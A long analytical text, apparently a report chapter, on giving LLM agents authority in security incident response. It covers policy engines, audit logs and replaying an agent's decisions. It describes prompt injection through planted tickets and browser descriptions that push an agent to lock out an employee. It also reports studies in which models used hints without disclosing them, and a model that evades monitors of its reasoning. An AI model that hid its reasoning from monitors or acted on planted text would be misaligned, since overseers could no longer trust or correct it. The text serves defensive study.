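An engineer who wants the Toronto agent to wait for approval before disabling an administrator's account can write that rule into the agent's instructions or build it into the tool that disables accounts. With the second option, ordinary code in the tool looks up the account in the staff directory and stops if the account has administrator rights.

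An instruction in the prompt is only part of what the model reads. It makes a call to disable an administrator less likely, but nobody can calculate by how much. A ticket or log line in the same context may have the opposite effect, as LogJack's planted commands sometimes did with Llama 3.3 70B. The code in the tool runs after the model has produced its call and reads only the account name and the directory entry, so the wording of a ticket cannot change the result.

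Code can test only facts that some system records, and it inherits any mistakes in those records. If the directory lists an administrator as an ordinary employee, the tool will disable the account without anyone's approval. Some sensible rules are also hard to code, such as "don't lock anyone out in the middle of urgent work", because the sign-in log doesn't record whether work is urgent. A person would understand that rule, and a model might apply it reasonably well.

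Some rules that look like code still depend on a model's judgment. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a language for rules that detect and repair damage an agent has done. Each rule names a tool, a condition and a remedy. A program starts the check every time the agent has used the tool. The condition is written in plain English, such as "a copy of a sensitive file is in an unprotected directory", and the agent judges whether it applies. Xiao and colleagues report that their system detected more than 90% of incidents. A SOC might find that useful, but because the agent is judging its own actions, the SOC should treat such a rule as an instruction.

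### Two hundred incidents, with and without the policy text

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) used 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC to test whether a written policy keeps a model's recommendations within the rules. About three quarters of the incidents involved malware or general "suspicious activity". The researchers chose the incidents for variety and usable records, so the sample is not random.

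Two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a description of each incident, a sample of its logs and an action catalog, the closed list of response actions an agent may propose or execute. The five actions in the catalog were collecting forensic evidence, isolating a host (cutting a computer off from the network), resetting administrator credentials, blocking an outgoing network address, and restoring a host. Isolating and restoring a host required approval. The models recommended actions for an analyst to review but could not carry them out.

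Each model wrote two plans per incident, one with the policy in its prompt and one without. Each line of the policy text covered one rule and gave the action, the severity, any step that had to come first and a short reason. In both versions, the catalog marked which actions needed approval, so the models had some information about the policy even without the text. The temperature was zero.

A plan violated an approval rule if it included isolation or restoration and the incident's record contained no evidence of approval. The table gives the number of plans out of 200. A few plans contained both violations.

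| Source of the plans | Policy text in the prompt? | Plans with a violation | Unapproved "restore host" | Unapproved "isolate host" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 72 | 65 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 174 | 173 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 108 | 104 | 9 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 94 | 89 | 9 |
| Analysts' own records | n/a | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of Claude's plans that broke the policy rose from 36% to 87% when the prompt included the policy text. For GPT-5.2 it fell from 54% to 47%, a change that Barbieri and colleagues consider too small to matter much in practice. Nearly all the change in both models came from "restore host". The researchers don't claim to know why Claude broke the policy more often. The policy text names the actions it restricts, which may have made Claude more likely to propose them, but the researchers did not test this.

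### How the verifier repairs a plan

The team then ran every plan through a verifier, which is ordinary rule-based code that checks an agent's proposed actions against policy and removes, adds or defers actions. This one supports three types of rule:

- A mandatory rule requires an action under certain conditions. The study's only example requires containment when the logs contain signs of a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that gives the attacker a command line.
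- An ordering rule requires one action before another. Here, a plan must collect forensic evidence before it restores a host, since restoring the host could destroy the evidence.
- An approval rule requires evidence that somebody has approved the action. The study has one for restoring a host and one for isolating it.

The paper illustrates the repairs with a plan that contains only "restore host":

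1. The mandatory rule does not apply to this incident, so the plan stays as it is.
2. Nothing in the plan collects evidence before the restoration. The verifier inserts "collect forensics" at the front and records an ordering violation. The plan is now "collect forensics, restore host".
3. Restoring a host needs approval, and the record contains none. The verifier removes the restoration and records a missing approval. Only "collect forensics" remains.

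In another mode, the verifier keeps the restoration in the plan and marks it for a person to decide. The verifier is deterministic in both modes, so anyone with the four rules can work out the result by hand.

The order of the steps matters. If the verifier removed the restoration first, the ordering rule would have nothing to act on and the plan would be empty. The rules may also conflict. Under the rules as the paper describes them, the verifier would insert "isolate host" in response to a reverse shell, and the approval rule would then remove it if the record contained no approval. The plan would comply with the policy, but the attacker's connection would stay open. None of the 200 incidents produced this conflict, but an engineer could find it by reading the rules.

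### What the violation rates measure

The analysts' perfect score is weak evidence that they followed the approval rules. A program built each analyst's plan from tasks in the SOAR platform, using keywords to match each task to an action in the catalog. The researchers had no approval logs for these actions, so they took the approvals from the same mapping. An analyst who isolated a computer without asking for approval would still have scored as compliant.

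The mapping probably also determined which of the models' plans passed. The paper reports where the models and the analysts disagreed across all 800 plans:

| Action | Proposed by the model only | Taken by the analyst only |
|---|---|---|
| Restore host | 431 | 0 |
| Block outgoing address | 90 | 0 |
| Isolate host | 35 | 43 |
| Reset administrator credentials | 14 | 515 |

The models' plans contained 431 restoration violations and 35 isolation violations, the same numbers as in the middle column. The mapping also yielded 191 isolation tasks across the 200 incidents, which would leave nine incidents without one, and each set of plans had eight or nine isolation violations. In this study, a violation therefore appears to mean that the model proposed a restricted action the analyst did not take, which measures disagreement with the analyst more directly than disobedience.

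The plan format also put the models at a disadvantage. A plan was a bare list of action names, and the catalog had no "request approval" action. A model could only recommend restoring a computer, subject to the analyst's approval, by writing "restore host", which the study counted as a violation. In a working SOC, submitting that proposal to someone who can approve it may be exactly what the policy requires.

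Almost no violations remained after verification, as expected when only the approval rules apply and the program removes every unapproved action. The verifier removed 466 actions. Barbieri and colleagues stress that no plan lost an action that the analyst had also taken. But the matching totals suggest that all 466 were actions the analyst had not taken, in which case removing them could not have had that effect. The result confirms that the code works, but not that the shortened plans were good responses.

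The mandatory and ordering rules never applied, because no incident had the signs of a reverse shell and no plan restored a host without collecting evidence first. In a separate check, the team tried 18 candidate rules and 14 candidate actions on the same incidents, and the verifier made every kind of repair it supports. This is a useful test of the verifier, but it doesn't measure how well models follow such rules.

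The team also repeated the whole exercise three times. The share of incidents with a violation stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%, and the verifier changed between 54.9% and 56.1% of the plans. These totals do not show whether each incident received the same plan each time, which a SOC that handles one incident at a time would want to know. In the main run, the verifier changed 448 of 800 plans. If it changed 448 in a second run, the two groups of changed plans could be identical or have as few as 96 plans in common.

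The effect on Claude holds despite these objections, because the same model received the same incidents and proposed restoring the host 108 more times with the policy text than without it. The finding comes from one prompt and one organization, so it doesn't show that policy text generally makes models less compliant. Still, it gives a SOC reason to test any new policy text on the model it uses, because the text can have the opposite of its intended effect.

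### One question, or a menu of playbooks

A SOC can combine an agent with fixed code in several ways, some of which leave more to the agent than others. The most restrictive keeps the playbook in control and uses the agent to answer one question. For example, before disabling the account in the last row of the Toronto table, the playbook could ask an agent whether any recent ticket explains a sign-in from Canada. The agent may search the tickets as it likes, but it must answer "yes", "no" or "unclear". The playbook disables the account as before if the answer is "no", and opens a ticket for an analyst if it is "yes" or "unclear".

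The agent cannot choose which account the playbook disables, skip the check for administrator rights, or close the alert. If the intruder has planted a false explanation, the worst result is that the account stays active until an analyst looks at the case, which could still be serious on a busy night. It would be much worse if the designer had let a "yes" from the agent close the alert, so the branches that follow the answer need as much care as the question.

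This arrangement recovers only part of the agent's advantage, because it works only if the playbook's author anticipated that tickets could matter. The system that starts its investigations with a fixed query has a similar trade-off in how it searches for evidence.

A SOC can leave more to the agent by letting it investigate freely and then choose from a list of reviewed playbooks. For the Toronto alert, the list might include "disable account", "revoke sessions only", "ask the employee's manager to confirm" and "close as travel". Elastic promotes its own version as a way to keep a model from inventing a firewall command, and the fixed steps do prevent that.

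The agent still decides whether to start a playbook and which one. It also decides which account to name, unless the playbook takes the name directly from the alert. A planted ticket could lead the agent to choose "close as travel", and every step of that playbook would then run as its reviewers intended.

### Tool calls behind a policy engine

An agent can have more freedom still if it calls individual tools, in any order, and a policy engine checks each call before it runs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built an engine of this kind. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on the arguments. For the Toronto alert, where the employee's account is "pshaw", it might contain three rules:

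- Allow searches of the sign-in log, the mailbox log and the tickets.
- Forbid "disable account" if the account is on a list of administrators, and ask a person instead.
- Allow "disable account" if the account is "pshaw".

The engine applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. It allows a call to disable "pshaw" but blocks a call to disable "pshah", the colleague with the similar name. The agent then receives an error message and can try something else. If the employee is an administrator, the call goes to a person.

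A policy this narrow could also stop the agent from doing the right thing. Suppose it discovers that the intruder has got into "pshah" as well. Progent allows a model to propose changes to the policy during the run, but separate code decides what happens to them. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one blocked. The engine checks this with a solver, a program that can determine whether any combination of arguments would satisfy the new rules but not the old ones. Permission to disable "pshah" would allow a call that the old policy blocked, so by default it needs approval. Until that approval came, the intruder would keep control of the second account.

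Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. With GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it, even though every proposed expansion of the policy was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

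The same setup may protect a SOC less well than it did in the tests, where a model wrote the initial policy from a user request that the researchers assume to be trustworthy. A SOC agent starts from an alert, and an attacker may have written parts of it, such as the browser description. It would be safer for engineers to write the policy by hand and for ordinary code to fill in the account name, but the protection would then depend on the engineers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent on this point because hand-written policies are prone to error. It also warns that planted text could loosen the policy during a run, but it seems to describe an earlier version of the engine, since requiring approval to expand the policy addresses this problem.

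Attacks in a SOC also differ from those in AgentDojo. An AgentDojo attacker typically wants something unrelated to the user's task, such as a copy of the inbox, and a narrow policy blocks it. In a SOC, disabling accounts is part of the task, so if an attacker used a log entry to trick the agent into disabling "pshaw" for no good reason, the action would pass all three rules. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

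In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule names an event, a check and a response. In the paper's example, an agent is about to transfer money, the check finds that the recipient is not a family member, and the program asks the user to confirm. An equivalent rule for the Toronto agent would ask a person to confirm whenever the agent is about to disable an account with administrator rights. An engineer writes the check as a function, so it can query the staff directory when the rule runs. Progent's rules test only the arguments of the call, so its list of administrators would need regular updates.

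If someone forgets to write a rule for a call, Progent blocks the call, which may delay a useful response. AgentSpec lets it go ahead because it intervenes only when a rule applies. When a rule does apply, AgentSpec can have the model reconsider its own action, which leaves the decision with the model.

According to Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code and added only milliseconds of delay. They also tested it on household robots and self-driving cars, but not on incident response.

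### Permitted actions that are still wrong

All these checks compare a proposed action with rules about what is allowed, so they catch a wrong action only if it breaks a rule. SOCpilot's plans contain action names without targets, so its verifier cannot distinguish a plan to isolate the wrong computer from a plan to isolate the right one. An engine that checks arguments can catch a wrong target, as the example of "pshah" shows, but only when an engineer can define the right target in advance. In the Toronto case, the alert includes the account name. In a larger intrusion, the purpose of the investigation is to find the affected accounts, so no rule can list them beforehand.

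A mistaken decision to do nothing is even harder to catch. SOCpilot's figures include a possible example. Analysts had reset administrator credentials in 191 incidents. The models wrote 764 plans for those incidents and left the reset out of 515. No rule required a reset, so the verifier did not add one. The analysts may not always have been right, but if some of those resets were necessary, plans that complied with the policy would have left attackers with working passwords.

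A mandatory rule could address cases where the agent fails to act. For the Toronto agent, the rule might require disabling the account whenever the facts match the last row of the playbook's table. But that would lock out the employee with the Canadian mobile connection regardless of what the agent found in the tickets, so there would be little reason to run the agent.

A weaker rule could let the agent close such an alert only if a register of approved changes lists the mobile provider, and otherwise require it to disable the account or open a ticket for an analyst. The agent could still avoid locking out an innocent employee, but it could no longer close the alert because of one note. The drawback is a ticket for every unusual sign-in that the register doesn't explain.

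### Letting the agent draft the playbook

The agent can also do its work before the incident. It might read a year of closed impossible-travel alerts, notice that many came from one mobile provider, and draft a new version of the playbook with a fourth question about that provider. Two analysts then review the draft. Its four yes-or-no questions give only 16 combinations of answers, so the analysts can check each one. Once the SOC adopts the playbook, the agent makes no decisions when an alert arrives, and a note from the help desk has no effect unless a playbook step fetches it.

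The agent's remaining influence is over what the reviewers see. They can check every branch in the draft but may not notice one that is missing. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that missing rules are the greater risk. They had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write safety rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71% of the hazards. A reviewer who read the rules one at a time would have found little to object to. Playbooks differ from robot safety rules, but reviewers of a drafted playbook should probably spend some time listing situations it doesn't mention.

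Drafting doesn't help with an incident nobody foresaw, but it could make playbooks cheaper to keep up to date.

### What SOCs delegate today

Few SOCs seem ready to let a model act freely, even behind a policy engine. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The participants used language models mainly for text work, such as incident reports, threat information summaries and training material. One SOC had moved model-drafted incident reports from testing to production. Another had built a tool that analyzed more than 300 emails its spam filters had missed.

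Most participants wanted help with triage and investigation but not automatic decisions. They complained that general-purpose models lacked information about their systems. One manager's model repeatedly flagged the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft.

There was at least one exception, and it closely resembles the Toronto alert. The chief information security officer of a company with more than 150,000 employees said it already used a language model to automate parts of incident response, including triage of "impossible traveler" alerts, and argued that the volume of alerts made automation unavoidable. The study does not report whether the application can disable an account or how often it is wrong.

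The analysts disagreed about taking that further step. One considered automated actions too risky, while another thought a slow response was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That is probably a fair comparison for the employee in the Toronto example, but locking the account that runs the payroll for a day could do far more harm.

These interviews show what some practitioners do and think, not how common it is. The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, with experience of language models. The paper's reviewers objected that it labels a finding "experience-based" even if only one participant had relevant experience, which can make a practice look better established than it is.

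Participants described human review as the usual safeguard, but a few admitted they did not always check a model's output. One manager expected people to skip the review once because the model had been reliable, then skip it again, until the model was making the decisions without anyone noticing. Analysts could fall into the same habit at approval gates. If SOCpilot's verifier had deferred unapproved actions instead of removing them, the plans Claude wrote with the policy text would have produced 182 requests for approval across 200 incidents.

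## Reconstructing why a response was taken

If nobody checks a response before it runs, someone may have to explain it afterwards. Suppose the SOC's software disables the account in the Toronto example, but the employee had signed in himself over his Canadian mobile connection, which he had told the help desk about. If he complains about losing access, an auditor has to find out what the system did, what information it used, and why it disabled the account instead of taking another action, such as opening a ticket.

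### What a playbook's log can establish

To reconstruct a playbook's response, the auditor needs the version that ran, the result of each lookup and the branch the playbook took. For the Toronto sign-in, all three checks returned no, which leads to the last row of the table in version 7 of the playbook. The auditor can also work out that a hardware key would have changed the outcome and that the employee's note to the help desk could not have.

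The log does not record why version 7 disables an account that signed in with a text-message code. The reason may be in the notes from the playbook's review, if the reviewers kept any.

This reconstruction works only if the platform saved the lookup results. If the log contains only "administrator check: no", the auditor can't tell whether the staff directory listed the account as ordinary or the playbook treated a missing reply as a no. Querying the directory again a month later may not help, because the employee could have become an administrator since.

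Edits outside version control can mislead an auditor even when the log looks complete. If an engineer corrects a condition directly in the platform's editor and the version number stays at 7, the SOC's archive holds a different version 7 from the one that ran, and the auditor may explain the decision with a rule that did not apply. The platform can prevent this by saving the playbook's full text with each run, or at least a hash of it, which is a short string computed from the text that almost certainly changes if the text does.

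### What an agent's record has to contain

An agent's record must hold much more, because anything the model read could have affected its output. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action:

- the tool call that the model proposed, with its arguments
- the policy checks on that call, their results and the policy version
- any human approval, including who gave it, when, and what text they saw
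- the command that actually ran
- its effects, such as a returned value or an error
- the documents and tool results that the agent drew on
- the versions of the agent's code and tools
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The log needs separate fields for the proposed call and the executed command. Suppose an agent tries to disable the wrong person's account, "pshah", and a policy engine blocks the call. Someone reading a log of proposed calls alone might conclude that the account had been disabled, while a log of executed commands alone would omit the attempt.

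To rerun a decision, a SOC also needs items that are not among the eight fields: the versions of the model and its instructions, the sampling settings, and the complete text the model read at each step. Saving the original documents may not be enough, because the program around the model sometimes replaces older parts of a long transcript with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the constraints users had set. If a summary dropped the instruction to read an employee's tickets, an auditor who saw only the original instructions would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored it.

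Shah and Kathrotia also want ordinary code to write the record, since a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They tested their record format on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a false claim about where some text came from or the reuse of an old approval. A log of tool calls was enough to locate the faulty step in 16.7% of the faulty runs, compared with 98.3% for the full record and 48.3% for the record without the fields that link each step to the text behind it. The researchers both chose the faults and designed the record to expose them, so the figures would probably be lower for real incidents.

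Existing agent logs often lack basic fields. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed published recordings of agents through a program that checks rules such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". In one recording, the agent searched a database, called a confirmation tool and then deleted something, and the program correctly did not flag the deletion. But the recordings from AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, contain no approvals, so the program flagged risky types of action whether or not anybody had approved them.

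On recordings of GPT-4o, the five rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 36 of 123 harmless runs. In the banking tasks they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs, because legitimate banking tasks also move money. None of the recordings had timestamps, so the program could not have checked whether an approval was recent. Kekatos and colleagues propose a twelve-field format to fill such gaps.

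A long record also has to be easy to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the relevant policy check. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct entry. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their format with a plain log, so an established logging product might have done better than the text search.

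### Protecting the record

An intruder or an employee who made a mistake may want to alter the record. AIDA's components can add to its ledger but not edit it, though someone who controls the server the ledger runs on presumably still could.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder puts the hash of each entry into the next one. If somebody edits the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the sixth. But the last entry has no successor, so a change to it would go unnoticed. In incident response, that entry may well record the action that disabled the account. The recorder therefore also computes a joint hash for every batch of entries. It publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain, which exposes an organization that keeps two complete but different versions of its log.

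The researchers tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The table gives the share of attempts that the checks detected as each protection was added.

| Tampering | Plain log | Linked entries | Batch hashes added | Outside publication added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

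These rates follow almost entirely from the mathematics of hashing, so the test mainly confirms that the program works. Recording an action took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. The team estimated that publication costs about $2.30 per 100,000 actions, but considers it worthwhile only when organizations in a dispute have no neutral party they both trust. For internal audits, linked entries on storage that nobody can overwrite are enough.

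Hashes can't show that the record is complete. If the agent can disable accounts without going through the recorder, the log will pass every check and still lack the action. Entries written after an intruder has taken over the machine are also unreliable, so a SOC should keep a copy of the record elsewhere. The same is true of a playbook's log.

### Two records of the same lockout

The table shows what the auditor might find for the Toronto alert under each system. In this comparison, the agent runs behind a policy engine with rules like those for "pshaw" in the Progent example.

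| | Playbook | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Alert for "pshaw": Leeds at 09:10, Toronto at 09:50 | The same alert, with its full text |
| Versions and settings | Playbook version 7, with a hash of its text | Model version, instructions version 12, tool definitions version 5, temperature 1.0 |
| Information read | VPN list: no match. Sign-in log: password and text-message code. Staff directory: not an administrator. | Every sign-in of the past week with its browser description, the mailbox activity, and the help-desk ticket with the employee's note |
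| Steps | No, no, no: last row of the table | Search sign-ins (pshaw, 7 days); read tickets (pshaw); disable account (pshaw) |
| Policy check | Third question of the playbook | Policy version 3: account matches the alert and is not on the administrator list, so the call may run |
| Approval | Not required | Not required |
| Result | Sessions revoked and account disabled at 09:51 | Account disabled at 09:53, sessions still open |
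| Stated reason | None | "New country, no phishing-resistant authentication, mailbox opened at once. Ticket does not name the provider's addresses." |
| Protection | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of the previous entry |

The playbook's column is nearly the whole record, while the agent's column summarizes several pages of text. Those pages show that a stranger tried and failed to sign in as "pshaw" the night before, with a browser description that looks odd. It reads "credential theft tool, account confirmed stolen", but anyone trying to sign in can send whatever description they like.

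The auditor can see from the agent's record what the agent did and what information it had, but can't be sure why it disabled the account after reading the employee's note. The agent's stated reason doesn't mention the strange browser description, but the description may still have affected the decision.

### Why a stated reason is not proof

A model writes its reason the same way it writes its tool call, one token at a time. A reason written before the call becomes part of the model's input and may influence the call, but one written afterwards can't have caused it. Either way, the stated reason may omit something that affected the call. Asking the agent a week later why it disabled an account would not help much, because the model would only read the record and write a new explanation.

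Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the output. Many recent models write out reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a common way to test its faithfulness is to plant a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which the model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding that a Stanford professor favors one of the other options, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

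In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues tested whether models disclose the hints they use, with six kinds of hint. Later papers summarize the results differently. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the disclosure rate well under 20%, whereas *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. In both summaries, models often used a hint without mentioning it. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal undesired behavior but can't rule it out.

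What an auditor can reconstruct also depends on which text the SOC saves. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that a keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. An auditor who had only the agent's closing report could therefore miss an influence that is stated in the reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues nevertheless leave the reasoning out of their records. They argue that its form varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

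Keyword searches can also mislead, because a model can mention a hint while checking its answer without having relied on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A reason can be true but incomplete, as when the Toronto sign-in did come from a new country, and this may have contributed to the agent's decision even if the browser description did too.

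A model's explanation can be convincing without being faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained each decision by editing the input in a way that should reverse it. Larger models' edits reversed the decision more reliably. One style of prompt made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people would point to, but less likely to change the model's own decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that training raised the agreement between the kind of intervention a model named in its reasoning and the correct kind from 0.378 to 0.474, but warns against reading this as greater faithfulness.

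Most of these tests use quiz questions or short texts, so their rates may not apply in a SOC. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. It cites a study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, although that study used only one kind of hint.

### OpenAI's statement on GPT-6 Astra

Auditors can't necessarily learn more from a newer model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer what Astra is doing from its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

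OpenAI bases its concern about evasion largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitors. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests without instructions to evade, which a SOC has more reason to look at. In some of these, the testers changed the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint. A second model then read Astra's reasoning and judged whether the change had influenced the answer.

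Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths. Astra tended to write less reasoning, and more often wrote none or almost none. When both models wrote more, most of the gap closed, but it remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions involving a patient's opinion. There the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale".

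In the test with the patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports the reverse pattern, so a SOC should save both the reasoning and the answer if it can. An agent built on a model like Astra might also disable an account without leaving any reasoning in the record.

### Replaying the decision

The auditor can test an explanation by running the system again. This is simple for the playbook because the platform reaches the last row every time it runs version 7 with the three saved replies. Anyone who works through the table on paper reaches the same row.

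Rerunning the agent on the same saved text may produce a different call, because a SOC that uses a commercial model can't fix every condition that Hydari and Iqbal list for an exact repeat. Each rerun therefore shows one thing the agent might have done, and a rerun that closes the alert doesn't prove that the original run was a fluke. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly says that tests of faithfulness should not treat a single run as definitive.

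In a rerun, the agent may also request information that it did not request originally. If it now searches 14 days of sign-ins instead of 7, the record of the original run has no result for that search. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the logs and tickets as they stood at 09:50, without the employee's later complaint. The auditor also needs access to the original model version.

Restoring the text the model had read just before it disabled the account, and rerunning only that step, takes less computation. But this text includes what the model had already written. If the browser description shaped those earlier sentences, deleting only the description would leave part of its influence in place.

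### Twenty runs with the field and twenty without

Suppose the auditor has the copy and reruns the whole investigation 40 times. In 20 runs the auditor leaves the stranger's browser description unchanged. In the other 20 the auditor replaces it with an ordinary one rather than deleting it, because an empty field might itself look suspicious. The auditor alternates between the two versions so that any change in server load affects both.

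| Browser description | Account disabled | Account left active |
|---|---|---|
| "Credential theft tool, account confirmed stolen" | 17 | 3 |
| Ordinary browser name | 3 | 17 |

The agent disabled the account in 85% of the runs with the suspicious text and 15% of those without it. If the text had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about 2 of every 100,000 such tests. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 40 to 84 percentage points.

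The SOC now knows that a stranger can make the agent much more likely to lock out an employee by making failed sign-in attempts with the right browser description. The SOC should fix this whatever happened in the original run.

As for the original run, the three lockouts without the text show that the agent might have disabled the account anyway. The auditor can put a limit on this possibility. Suppose the true rates are exactly 85% and 15%, and imagine 100 runs with the suspicious text, each repeated with the same random draws and only the text changed. The agent disables the account in 85 of the runs with the text and in 15 of the repeats. At most 15 of the 85 would therefore have ended in a lockout without it. The text made the difference in at least the remaining 70, a share of

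(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.85 − 0.15) / 0.85 ≈ 82%

Here p₁ and p₀ are the lockout rates with and without the text. If the original run took place under the same conditions as the reruns, the chance that the lockout would not have happened without the text is at least 82%. The auditor still can't tell whether this run would have ended in a lockout anyway, and the 82% depends on rates estimated from only 20 runs each.

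The comparison also doesn't show how the text influenced the model's decision. The model may have treated "account confirmed stolen" as a finding by the security team, which would be a successful prompt injection. Or it may have inferred from the line that someone was attacking the account, which would be a sensible inference. Other evidence could have mattered just as much. A decision can depend on two facts at once, so removing the mailbox activity might also cut the lockouts from 17 to 3.

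The reruns can also show how far to trust the agent's stated reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness using the same kind of change to one factor. An explanation should mention the factor if changing it changed the decision, and leave it out otherwise. The auditor could count how many of the 17 lockouts with the suspicious text came with a reason that mentions the browser description. If only one or two did, the lack of any mention in the original record would be very weak evidence that the description didn't affect the decision.

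### What an agent's account can add

A fair objection is that the playbook's log is exact but gives a reviewer very little information. It would contain the same three "no" results for a thief as for the employee, and it doesn't show that a help-desk ticket existed. The agent's record includes the ticket and the agent's claim that the ticket doesn't list the provider's addresses. The auditor can check that claim whether or not it influenced the decision. If it is true, the help desk could start recording those addresses, and the next employee with a Canadian connection might keep his access.

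OpenAI's tests partly support this objection. Although Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor's, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. A model's reasoning can provide useful leads even when it is incomplete.

People also leave imperfect records, as the missing approval logs in Barbieri and colleagues' study showed. An analyst who disabled the employee's account might write "impossible travel, suspected theft" and leave out that his shift was ending and that he hadn't opened the tickets. He might not realize that the strange browser description had affected his decision.

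An auditor can question a human analyst about what he remembers, which is impossible with an agent. But the auditor can run an agent on the same alert another 40 times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which makes its explanation easier to test in this respect than a person's. The SOC must have saved the model version, the settings and the evidence for this test, because the agent's closing report alone is not enough.

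## What playbook review and testing can still establish

An auditor can rerun an alert 40 times after a lockout to see how the agent tends to behave, but a SOC would rather know that before it gives the agent response authority. Teams that maintain playbooks already have ways to check a workflow before it goes live, mostly borrowed from software engineering. All of these checks can be applied to an agent, but most establish less about an agent than about a playbook.

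| Practice | What it establishes for the Toronto playbook | What it establishes for the agent | What the SOC must add for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The response to every combination of the three answers | Which tools the agent has and what instructions it receives | Review of permissions and of the code that checks tool calls |
| One test per branch | Each branch leads to the intended action | The agent handled those particular inputs correctly once | Many varied cases, with several runs of each |
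| Dry run on past incidents | How often each branch would have run, and against whom | How the agent handled those alerts on that occasion | Logs and tickets as they stood at the time, and realistic replies to its actions |
| Regression tests | An edit changed only the intended rows | Whether errors became noticeably more common | Repeated runs of both the old and the new version |
| Change approval | The approver knows the new logic | The approver knows what changed in the setup, but not its effect | Test results for the exact combination of model, instructions and tools |
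| Rollback | The old logic is back | The old behavior is back if the old model is still available | Removal of notes the agent has stored, and a playbook to fall back on |
| Periodic exercises | The trigger, the credentials and the approvers still work | The same | Exercises in which the agent is wrong or unavailable |

### Reading a playbook and reading a prompt

Two analysts reviewing the Toronto playbook can go through the eight combinations of answers and agree on the outcome of each. They may overlook a situation, such as the employee with the Canadian connection, but once someone describes a sign-in to them, they can work out what the playbook will do.

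The agent's instructions are shorter and easier to read, but both analysts might approve every word and still disagree about whether the agent will accept the help-desk note. Rereading the prompt won't settle this, because the response also depends on the billions of numbers the model learned in training. In the SOCpilot experiment, a sensible-looking policy text more than doubled the number of Claude's plans that broke the policy, an effect no reviewer could have predicted from the text.

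Reviewers can learn more from an agent's list of tools than from its instructions, because the list limits what the agent can do however it interprets those instructions. They should therefore spend much of their time on the tools, the permissions behind them and the code that checks each call.

### Eight tests, or twenty-seven

An engineer can test the playbook with eight invented sign-ins, one for each combination of answers. Since the logic is deterministic, one run of each is enough.

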